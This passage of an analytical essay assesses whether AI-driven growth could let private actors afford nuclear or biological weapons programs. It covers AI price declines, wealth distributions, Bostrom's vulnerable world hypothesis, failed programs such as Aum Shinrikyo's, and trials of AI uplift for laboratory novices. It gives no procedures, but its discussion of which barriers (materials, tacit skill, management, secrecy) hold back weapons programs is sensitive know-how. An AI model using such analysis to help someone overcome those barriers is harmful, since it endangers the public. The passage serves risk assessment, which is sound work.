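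AI researchers' forecasts are much less cautious. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because automated AI research will compress years of progress into one. Erdil is more doubtful than the review of explosive growth might suggest. In a debate hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent. They disagreed mainly over whether AI systems can improve themselves very far with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he predicts that robots in 2027 will fold laundry at roughly human speed. A weapons program on the scale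 of Oak Ridge would need robots that could do the work of construction crews.

### Cheap thinking and expensive plant

The price of AI itself has fallen extremely fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured capability by scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, 725 times less.

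The trend measured in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers the years since 2023 and varies a good deal. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls by 66 percent a quarter at first, but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates of the yearly fall that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suspects that investors' money is holding prices below cost. Another points out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expects those costs to fall much more slowly. Still, even a threefold fall each year would be far faster than any in the consumer price data.

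No physical good has ever become cheaper as quickly as AI has. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI's price has fallen 18 times faster than the price of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than the price of electricity fell in the century up to 1973. If those multiples compare exponential rates, batteries got about 13 percent cheaper each year and electricity less than 5 percent.

The AI boom is making some physical inputs more expensive. Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for memory chips and other supplies that data centers need. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the increases are now reaching consumer electronics. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $41 billion, which is more than the whole Manhattan Project cost after adjusting for consumer price inflation.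 About two thirds of the money goes to computing equipment and the rest to real estate and power.

Meanwhile, Furman reports that, after adjusting for construction costs, spending on nonresidential buildings other than data centers and power fell by 13 percent over the past year, and spending on factories fell by 22 percent. The boom may have caused part of this decline, since in Furman's model it raises interest rates, which discourages other investment. Shortages could also ease once chipmakers and power companies expand. But these figures give no sign that AI has begun to make industrial plant cheap. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that, at least until the end of the decade, the physical parts of scientific research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts.

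### The Manhattan Project with free research

In the Manhattan Project's accounts, Los Alamos and the separate research budget together made up about 8 percent of the total cost. If AI reduced the cost of all research and design to zero and other costs stayed the same, a $35 billion program with the same cost breakdown would still cost about $32 billion.

In general, if research and design make up a fraction *r* of a program's cost, making them free multiplies the total by 1 − *r*, so the program becomes:

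1/(1 − *r*) times cheaper

For the Manhattan Project, the result is 1.08, which also limits how much the 13-fold yearly fall in AI prices could save. If research costs fell at that rate, they would drop from 8 percent of the project's original total cost to 0.6 percent in the first year, and further declines would save almost nothing.

The 8 percent may be too small, because engineers also designed the factories and managers ran them. A much more generous assumption is that AI also eliminates all operating costs, including wages and electricity. That would leave only the cost of the plant outside the research budget, or about 68 percent of the original total. The accounts do not separate engineering from the rest of the plant's cost. If engineering made up a fifth of it and also became free, 54 percent of the original total would remain, so the program's cost would still fall by less than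 half.

This bound applies only to a repeat of the same program with the same plant. Free research might also lead to a cheaper way to reach the same result, which would save more than the research budget. A program that did not need to pursue several approaches at once could save on plant too, though that saving comes from knowing what worked in 1945 and does not require AI. The saving from free research would also be much larger where expertise makes up most of the cost. If *r* were 90 percent, free research would cut the program's cost to a tenth. The Manhattan Project is therefore a poor example of what a technology explosion would make affordable, even though it is the yardstick in the cost argument.

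### If robots also build the factories

About two thirds of the labor on the Manhattan Project was construction work, so robots that could build would cut costs far more than free research would. If research were free, raw materials kept their price, and robots made everything else ten times cheaper, materials would make up more than a third of the remaining cost.

| Assumption | Share of the original cost that remains | Cost of a $35 billion program |
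|---|---|---|
| Research and design are free | 92% | $32 billion |
| All operating costs are free too | 68% | $24 billion |
| A fifth of the remaining plant cost is free too | 54% | $19 billion |
| Research is free, materials cost the same, all else is 10 times cheaper | 14% | $5 billion |
| Research is free, materials cost the same, all else is 100 times cheaper | 6% | $2 billion |

The last two rows are illustrations, and no robot can yet produce savings like these on a construction site. They still show why cheaper construction matters to the first premise. Making construction ten times cheaper, on top of free research, lowers the cost by a further $27 billion. Making it a hundred times cheaper saves only another $3 billion, because by then most of the remaining cost is materials.

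Multiplying these savings by the growth rates in the earlier table would mostly count the same gain twice. Robots that cut the cost of a weapons plant would also cut the cost of houses, roads and ordinary factories, and those wider savings would make up much of any explosive growth. The plant's cost could even fall more slowly than that of other goods if its materials or energy stayed scarce while billions of new machines added to demand for them.

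The gain would also depend on already having wealth. Robots would make construction cheap by undercutting construction workers, so a group that lived on wages could lose income as fast as the price of the plant fell. But a group that owned robots, land or shares in AI companies could afford a state-scale program within a few years of an industrial explosion.

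## Who could pay, and who would build

A few companies and several dozen people can already afford the Manhattan Project, which cost about $35 billion after adjusting for inflation. None is known to have tried to build anything like it. The third premise of the cost argument therefore depends on how many more actors economic growth would enable to afford such a program, and how likely each would be to build a weapon and use it.

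### Companies and fortunes

Amazon still expects to make $220 billion of capital investments in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). At that rate, it would spend the cost of the Manhattan Project every two months. The figures for three other companies come from EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. The Manhattan Project's peak year is the best comparison for a year of such spending as a share of output. That year cost 0.4 percent of GDP by Berg and Ho's estimate, and the same share today is about $130 billion.

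| Company | Capital spending | Multiple of $35 billion | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion in 2026 | 6.3 | 0.7% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion in 2026 | 5.7 | 0.6% |
| Meta | $130–145 billion in 2026 | 3.9 | 0.4% |
| Microsoft | $41 billion in one quarter | 1.2 | 0.5%, at a yearly rate |

All four companies are therefore making an effort at least as large, relative to the economy, as the United States made in the bomb project's most expensive year. They are spending most of it on data centers and have little cash left over. Amazon's capital spending exceeded its cash from operations by $42.4 billion over the past 12 months. Alphabet's did so by $9.1 billion in the third quarter, when it invested a record $51.4 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Both companies' shares fell after they published these results. Amazon's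 operating income was $28.1 billion in the third quarter (Amazon, 2026), so it could still pay for a repeat of the Manhattan Project with less than four months' operating income. But its investors watch its spending closely and would ask where the money had gone.

Some private fortunes also exceed the Manhattan Project's cost of about $35 billion. In March, Forbes (2026) counted 3,428 billionaires with a combined $20.1 trillion. A Sky News report on the list puts the tenth-richest person at $148 billion and the 120th at $20 billion, which suggests about 60 people had at least $35 billion. By December 1, Elon Musk had $890 billion, enough for 25 Manhattan Projects, and Jeff Bezos had $377 billion, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a later Forbes ranking. They were the only two people who could have paid $270 billion, the project's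 equivalent by share of national output.

These fortunes are mostly shares, and their value swings widely. Musk's had passed $1 trillion in early October, as Burleigh (2026) reports in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, lost $44 billion in the latest month covered by the Forbes ranking, more than the Manhattan Project cost. An owner who sold tens of billions of dollars in shares to fund a weapon would push down the share price and attract attention. The figures are therefore best read as upper limits on what these people could spend.

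### A state project that a company took over

For the first three decades of the space age, only governments developed rockets that could reach orbit. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, first flew its Falcon 9 in 2010. The following year, NASA used a cost model based on past programs to estimate that developing the rocket would have cost about $4 billion by the agency's usual methods, or $1.7 billion with a more commercial approach. SpaceX reported spending about $300 million, plus $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, which had contributed to the design. By these figures, NASA's usual methods would have cost 10 to 13 times as much as SpaceX spent.

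That saving came from running the project differently, not from AI or economic growth. This suggests that a government program's budget can be far higher than the lowest possible cost of the program.

However, SpaceX had a lot of help. NASA shared the cost of development and promised to buy flights, and the company built on half a century of government engineering. It could hire openly, order from ordinary suppliers and keep going after three public launch failures of Falcon 1. A private weapons program would have to do without most of this. Falcon 9 is good evidence that a company can take over a state-scale project when the state wants it to, but much weaker evidence that a company could carry out a project that every government would try to stop.

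### How quickly the number of payers grows

Large fortunes roughly follow a *Pareto distribution*, in which the number of people richer than some amount *C* falls off as a power of *C*:

*N*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* measures how quickly the number of people falls as wealth rises. If a program's relative cost falls by a factor *F* for everyone, the number of people who can afford it is multiplied by *F*^*a*. With *a* at 1.5, a 100-fold fall in cost multiplies that number by 100^1.5, or 1,000. The number grows faster than the cost falls because there are so many more moderately rich people than extremely rich ones.

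The Forbes list gives a way to estimate the exponent. Besides the two fortunes above, it places the 645th-richest person at $6.5 billion.

| Range of wealth | People above the lower figure | People at or above the upper figure | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3,428 | 645 | 0.9 |
| $6.5 billion to $20 billion | 645 | 120 | 1.5 |
| $20 billion to $148 billion | 120 | 10 | 1.2 |
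| Whole range | 3,428 | 10 | 1.2 |

So an exponent of 1.5 fits the middle of the list but is too high for the whole. Starting from the 60 people with at least $35 billion, it predicts about 12,000 billionaires, whereas Forbes found fewer than 3,500. Forbes may have missed some of the smaller fortunes, but probably not thousands of them. With an exponent of 1.2, a 100-fold fall in cost raises the number of people who could pay from 60 to about 15,000, compared with 60,000 at 1.5. Both figures are extrapolations to fortunes of $350 million, well below the $1 billion at the bottom of the list.

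The formula also assumes that everyone's wealth grows by the same proportion. Suppose AI increases the total wealth of the world's billionaires tenfold. If every fortune grows tenfold, everyone who now has at least $3.5 billion will be able to afford a $35 billion program, and the number of payers will rise from 60 to about 1,100. If the whole gain instead goes to the 60 people already above the threshold, they will gain an average of about $3 trillion each, and the number of payers will stay at 60.

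Recent gains fall between these cases. UBS (2026), the Swiss bank, found that billionaires' total wealth grew by nearly 25 percent in 2026, to $19.7 trillion, while their number grew by 13 percent, to 3,302. The average fortune therefore grew by about 10 percent. In a Pareto distribution, the average would have stayed the same if all fortunes had grown at the same rate, so the gains went disproportionately to the top. UBS also identifies 440 billionaires who invest heavily in ambitious, highly uncertain ventures, with AI the largest field. Their wealth has grown by 19.3 percent a year since 2020, more than twice as fast as that of billionaires overall.

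If AI wealth keeps concentrating, growth will add fewer capable actors than the Pareto example suggests. It will also give the richest ones larger budgets than most governments have, which would let them attempt projects far more ambitious than repeating the Manhattan Project. The risk would then come from a few actors instead of many, and whether that is safer depends largely on who they are.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

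Most actors who could pay for a nuclear weapon have never built one. Dozens of governments could find $35 billion over several years, but only nine states have nuclear weapons. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument that enough capable actors would still lead to disaster.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing crimes, no institution can reliably solve global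 problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

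Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a few household items. Szilard might have persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, but students and dismissed professors would have guessed the reason for the ban, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. The government could then have tried to confiscate the items, which were everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under harsh surveillance, while in the pessimistic version society collapses.

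The danger to civilization in this scenario comes from hundreds of people who each destroy one city, since one person would still find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities. Bostrom thinks that this outcome "almost follows from the law of large numbers", given that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion, extortion or curiosity.

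Bostrom describes two further scenarios. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people can make one bulky, fairly small bomb in a year. He doubts that this would quite count as a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably survive, but the threat from a well-funded terrorist group would grow substantially. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same team also needs a year, but a single attack kills billions. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough, and groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already sought weapons of mass destruction.

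Ease and destructiveness can therefore substitute for each other. Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people. Reaching it would take 12,000 attacks that each killed 100,000 people, or 1,200 that each killed a million. The Manhattan Project produced only a few bombs by the end of the war, so a repeat of it by one billionaire would be terrible but would fall far below that threshold. The cost argument has a less demanding conclusion, since it concerns destruction on a scale once possible only for great powers.

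The projects in Bostrom's scenarios are also much easier than any that growth alone is likely to produce soon. The moderately easy one takes five person-years, while the Manhattan Project took about 220,000, or 44,000 times as many. A program's relative cost would take 22 years to fall by that factor in the fast case described earlier, with 30 percent growth, and about 270 years in the slow case.

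### What a small chance per actor adds up to

Let *p* be the chance that a capable actor builds such a weapon and uses it in a given year without anyone stopping it. If there are *N* such actors and their decisions are independent, the probability of at least one attack in a year is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

This is a *hazard rate*, the probability of a catastrophe in each period given that none has yet occurred. Nobody has measured *p*. The table uses one chance in 10,000 as an illustration.

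| Capable actors | Chance of an attack in one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 15,000 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With few capable actors, the yearly risk of an attack is almost proportional to their number, so each new one adds about as much risk as the last. With 100,000, an attack is practically certain even if *p*, the chance that a given actor attacks in a given year, is only one in 10,000. But the result is just as sensitive to *p*. If *p* were one in a million, 100,000 actors would bring the yearly risk to only 9.5 percent, and if it were one in a billion, to 0.01 percent.

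*p* is probably very low for the richest people. They are few and well known, and any government that suspected them could seize their property and arrest them. Most would also have to give up a life that very few people would want to lose. UBS reports that self-made billionaires hold more than two thirds of billionaire wealth, and someone who has spent decades building a company is unlikely to belong to the apocalyptic residual. Amodei makes a similar point about skill, which he says seldom goes together with the wish to kill.

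These protections weaken as the cost falls. Among 15,000 people with $350 million or more, many would be unknown to the public, and some would have inherited their money without having to show patience or judgment. If the cost fell far enough for ordinary people to pay, the actors would be as varied as the population. The number of actors, *N*, would then rise together with *p*, so the hazard rate would grow faster than *N*.

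Companies are harder to use for such a purpose, because a large project needs many people to cooperate. Suppose each employee has an independent 1 percent chance per year of reporting it. The probability that everyone keeps the secret for a year is 95 percent with five people, but about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 people. Real groups can do better by choosing loyal members and telling them little. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were building, although Soviet spies found out a great deal. AI could further reduce the protection that comes from needing many people. A company that replaced its staff with robots and AI systems would lose the people who might refuse to take part or talk to the police, though the systems themselves could be built to refuse.

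Disaster looks certain mainly because of the assumption that actors' choices are independent. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a particular weapon appeals to none of the people who could build it, and a 10 percent chance that each of them has a yearly probability of one in 1,000 of using it. The average yearly probability per actor is still one in 10,000. But with 100,000 actors, the chance of an attack in a year is 10 percent instead of near certainty, because the extra actors add risk only if the weapon appeals to someone. Uncertainty about human motives therefore limits how confident anyone can be that an attack will or will not happen.

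Dependence between actors can also make things worse. Bostrom notes that an attack would put the idea in everyone's mind, so a first success could raise *p* for all the remaining actors. The long-run average number of attacks might be the same as if the actors were independent, but the attacks would come in clusters, and a government prepared for one at a time might face several at once.

Counting rich people also misses those who could get the money or the weapon in another way. A movement of 3,500 supporters with $10 million each could raise $35 billion without a single billionaire, though it would have as much trouble keeping a secret as a company would. An insider in a state program might not need a fortune. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) cites a Brookings estimate that an American B83 hydrogen bomb cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including its development.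 That is about $10.5 million today, which every billionaire could afford, but the governments that own such bombs do not sell them. Any failure to guard existing weapons could therefore matter more than decades of economic growth.

### Hanson's objection

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson objected that if technology were giving small groups ever more power to destroy, the trend should show up in historical data. Hanson accepts that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable. But many people in the technology industry say that individuals and small groups are becoming more dangerous, through guns, bombs, poison, germs, aircraft, hacking or financial crashes. Hanson had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing this for any of these harms.

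Hanson's post quotes two other writers in support. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, asserted in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one could have 200 or 2,000 years earlier. In 2018 the researcher Anders Sandberg plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality through history and found that lethality per weapon had risen faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

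Sandberg's result is a serious problem for the claim that the cost of lethality has been collapsing, but less of one for the part of the cost argument that concerns growth. If a dollar buys about as much lethality in a small weapon as in a large one, a group with 100 times the money can buy 100 times as much, even if weapons never become better value. The need for support teams is a stronger obstacle, since money does not guarantee loyal and competent staff. A commenter on Hanson's post replied that thieves pay for neither the construction nor the team, though a stolen weapon might be of little use without people who know how to handle it.

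The main reply to Hanson is that very rare events leave little record. If the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack had been 1 percent since 1945, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been 44 percent. The lack of an attack is therefore close to what one would expect even if the risk were substantial, and it is even weaker evidence on whether the risk has been rising. Few small groups in the past have had the resources of a state. The roughly 60 people who can now pay for a Manhattan Project have had the money for only a short time, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of misusing it, a decade without an attack would still be likely.

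Nielsen adds a reason why survival so far is poor evidence about new weapons. The number of possible arrangements of matter is so vast that chance has explored only a minute fraction of them, even over billions of years, so an easy way to cause a catastrophe could exist without anyone or anything having stumbled on it. People who understand the underlying science can look directly where the danger lies. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the American president's chief of staff and an expert in explosives, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics, but he could not have learned from his long experience with ordinary explosives that the bomb would work.

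Nielsen calls the opposite view the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if the world stays in Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen sees many possible positions between the two hypotheses. The cost argument is one of them, because it can hold in a world where attacks become more common but civilization survives them all.

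Rarity can explain the lack of a visible trend only for the very largest attacks. Attacks that kill dozens or hundreds of people are common enough to reveal one. If small groups had been growing steadily more capable, their ordinary attacks should have become deadlier too, and Hanson reasonably expects those who warn of the trend to show it in the data.

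## Barriers that money does not remove

Small groups' attacks have not grown steadily deadlier, possibly because lack of money seldom held those groups back. If cost was the main obstacle, most well-funded programs should have succeeded, so their record is a test of the second premise, that cost is sometimes the binding constraint.

The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known private example. Japanese officials estimated its assets at over 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion (about $2.2 billion at today's prices), according to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The cult had about 40,000 to 60,000 members, most of them in Russia. Its science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members, including skilled scientists. Over about five years, Aum tried to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical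 weapons. The nuclear and biological efforts failed. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, but fell far short of the Armageddon its leaders wanted to start.

### What money does to each barrier

A well-funded weapons program can still fail because it lacks controlled materials, practical skill or good management, or because somebody discovers it. More money affects each of these barriers differently.

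Governments restrict some materials to approved buyers, and a private group cannot change that by offering more money. In 1994 a senior Aum member reportedly made eight trips to Russia with a budget of $15 million to buy a nuclear weapon, and came back without one. A rich state can instead produce the material itself, as the United States did at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Raw materials can also be scarce. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, and Ord lists a shortage of uranium as a significant constraint on the Soviet and Japanese programs. But lower-grade ore is so plentiful that nobody could have kept control of uranium permanently. Money can therefore overcome this barrier, but only in very large amounts, since the buyer has to pay for mines and factories.

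*Tacit knowledge*, practical skill that nobody has written down, is harder to buy. Someone who has only read a welding manual cannot weld. A group can hire people who have the skill if they are willing and the group dares to approach them. In the fall of 1994, Aum tried and failed to recruit Russian weapons engineers to restart a plant it had closed after an accident. A group can also pay for training, but that takes time.

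Good management is even harder to buy. The American bomb program started slowly because, as Ord describes it, the program was stuck in a badly run committee. British scientists sent over a report on their most advanced results, and the committee's head filed it without showing it to his own scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to America to find out why nobody had replied. The government then committed fully to the program, which brought in very capable managers as well as money.

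Spending more on a secret weapons program can make it easier to discover, because every new building, supplier and employee is another chance of detection. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues studied this problem in the cult Aum Shinrikyo by interviewing imprisoned members over three years. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprints their main observations. The Japanese police were remarkably lax, yet even the expectation of a raid badly disrupted the cult's weapons work. Secrecy can also worsen a program's shortage of skill. Aum's leaders did most of the key work themselves, which kept it secret but cut them off from other people's skills.

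Aum also had severe management problems. Danzig and his colleagues found that its strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programs, but put people with poor judgment in charge of them. *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) likewise blames fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leaders. These problems do not prove that such a group must fail. Danzig's team concluded that the chemical program was more capable than the subway attack suggested, and that Aum achieved successes by persisting after many failures and accidents. With another few years free of police interference, it might have done much more harm.

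### Three failures and a success

The table compares Aum with three national nuclear programs. The durations of the national programs come from Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), which counts from the decision to pursue a bomb until success or abandonment. The governments kept their budgets secret, so the money and staff figures are rough estimates that others published later.

| Program | Money | Staff | Duration | Outcome |
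|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | about $1 billion in assets | over 300 in its science ministry | about 5 years | nuclear and biological efforts failed; chemical attacks killed people but far fewer than intended |
| Iraq, before 1991 | estimates of up to $10 billion | several thousand | 9 years | no weapon |
| Libya | at least $100 million for purchases from the Khan network | few trained specialists | 33 years | no weapon |
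| South Africa | about 700–800 million rand | a few hundred at a time on the weapons themselves | 5 years | six weapons, later dismantled |

Libya was able to buy nuclear equipment but had few people who could use it. In the 1990s, it became a customer of A. Q. Khan, who had led part of Pakistan's nuclear program and ran a black-market network that sold equipment to other governments. The purchases saved Libya from having to develop the equipment, but much of it was still in crates when Libya gave up the program in 2003. By then, American and British intelligence agencies had penetrated the network and intercepted a shipment, so buying from Khan had made Libya's program easier to discover.

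Iraq is a less clear failure because the Gulf War ended its program in 1991, and nobody knows whether a few more years would have been enough. Still, Iraq had already taken three times as long as the Manhattan Project without producing a bomb. If the highest estimate is right, it had also spent about $26 billion in today's money, three quarters of what the Manhattan Project cost.

South Africa's nuclear weapons program cost between about half a billion and two billion of today's dollars, depending on the exchange rate, or at most about 6 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. This supports the cost argument's first premise by showing that a later program can be far cheaper than the first one, but it makes the second premise harder to defend. Aum had about as much money as South Africa spent, and well over a thousand people have that much today. If money were the only obstacle, some of them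 could have built a bomb already.

Only a country with advantages like South Africa's could build a bomb at such a low price. South Africa mined its own uranium, had trained engineers and an established nuclear research program, and did not have to hide from its own police. A billionaire with the same budget would have none of these advantages and would have to buy whichever of them were for sale. The South African figure is therefore a good estimate of what a small bomb program costs a capable state, but not of what it would cost a private group.

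### Why later nuclear programs took longer

In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries could produce nuclear bombs without great difficulty. In 1992 the novelist Tom Clancy wrote that a sufficiently wealthy individual could build a thermonuclear weapon in five to ten years, a claim the political scientist Graham Allison later cited in a book on nuclear terrorism. If Schelling and Clancy were right, later nuclear programs should have been faster than earlier ones.

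Later nuclear weapons programs have succeeded less often and taken longer than earlier ones. Hymans counts 17 states that made a dedicated effort to build a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, after about 17 years on average, and the outcome of Iran's program was still undecided. South Africa took only five years, so Pakistan and North Korea must have taken about 23 on average. If the starting date made no difference, there would be about a 1 percent chance that every unsuccessful program would fall in the later group, whether or not one counts Iran's. Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable because governments hide their programs, but he finds the same trend in the other lists.

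Neither money nor basic knowledge explains this pattern well. China and Pakistan were among the poorest states to get the bomb. Most of the later programs began with years of experience running a research reactor, which the first three programs lacked.

Hymans's explanation is management. A bomb program needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to work carefully for years, and they do so when leaders respect their professional independence. Rules limit how far a leader can interfere in states with strong institutions, but nothing stops a ruler whose state runs on personal loyalty from setting impossible deadlines or promoting favorites. A Carnegie Endowment review of the book (2013) contrasts China, where the gifted manager Nie Rongzhen had the freedom to run the program well, with Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974 but his generals never delivered one.

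Other scholars accept that management matters but doubt that it explains so much. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), points out that by this reasoning the Soviet Union and China were both the kind of state that should have failed, yet the Soviet program was the second fastest in history. The American program was the fastest, although the United States scores lower than Britain, France, South Africa or Israel on Hymans's measure of government capacity. Fuhrmann thinks political will deserves more credit, since the speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without the war.

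Gaurav Kampani's review questions the Iraqi case, which he considers Hymans's strongest. Saddam Hussein left his nuclear scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, and they still made little progress. The chief scientist was partly to blame, because he ran the program in an authoritarian way and kept its teams from talking to each other. But Iraq also had too few trained people and a weak industrial base. Kampani asks why the same government succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons if its style of rule was the obstacle. His objection suggests that the nuclear program failed because it needed more industry and expertise than those programs did.

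The trend may also partly reflect a change in who tried to build a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and most states with strong industries and competent governments have since decided against nuclear weapons. Michael Chase, another reviewer, observes that the countries most likely to succeed quickly would be American allies such as South Korea and Japan, which rely on American protection instead. The later attempts were therefore mostly made by poorly governed states, and they give little information about what a rich, well-run organization could do. A company like SpaceX is closer to South Africa than to Libya in that respect, but it would also have to keep its work secret from its own government, which South Africa's program did not have to do.

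### Skill and biological weapons

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) makes a parallel argument about biological weapons. She describes their development as difficult, slow and expensive, with results that rarely meet expectations however much a program invests. In an interview summarized by George Mason University (2024), she says policy experts underestimate the difficulty because they reason from nuclear weapons, where the main problem is obtaining scarce materials rather than, as in biology, the necessary knowledge.

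Hymans and Ouagrham-Gormley agree that money alone achieves little, but they differ about nuclear weapons, where Hymans considers management a bigger barrier than materials. Both can be right about different actors. A government can usually get or make the materials eventually, so management determines how long its program takes, but a private group may never obtain them.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argues that people exaggerate how much protection a lack of skill provides. It says the term "tacit knowledge" covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. A beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, and can learn to follow a long procedure in weeks or months. Diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years of experience.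 American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is common.

This undermines Ouagrham-Gormley's argument more for some projects than for others. Her argument is about weapons development programs, whose managers expected more than a beginner could deliver. Jia and colleagues think some harmful work would not need expert judgment at all. Since basic skill is widespread, attacks must be rare partly because of other barriers, including that very few biologists want to kill anyone.

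### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

AI could make money more useful by supplying the skill that well-funded groups lacked. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this so far, a randomized trial by the research organization Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them internet access and the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters, and gave the other 76 only internet access. Neither group received scientific instruction.

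Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference far too small to mean anything. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding against 55 percent, though this too could have been chance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

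Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The plausible range for the core result runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the success rate, nearly nine out of ten novices would still have been unsuccessful. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that many of them needed to see what a procedure looks like.

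AI helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study had 57 novices, and its models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, all released in the spring of 2025. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Since both studies used models of about the same age, the difference between their results probably comes from the physical work and from how well people used the models.

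Earlier laboratory trials were too small to show whether AI helps. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 trial with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped, and another with ten, in which the AI group did somewhat better.

### What newer models may change

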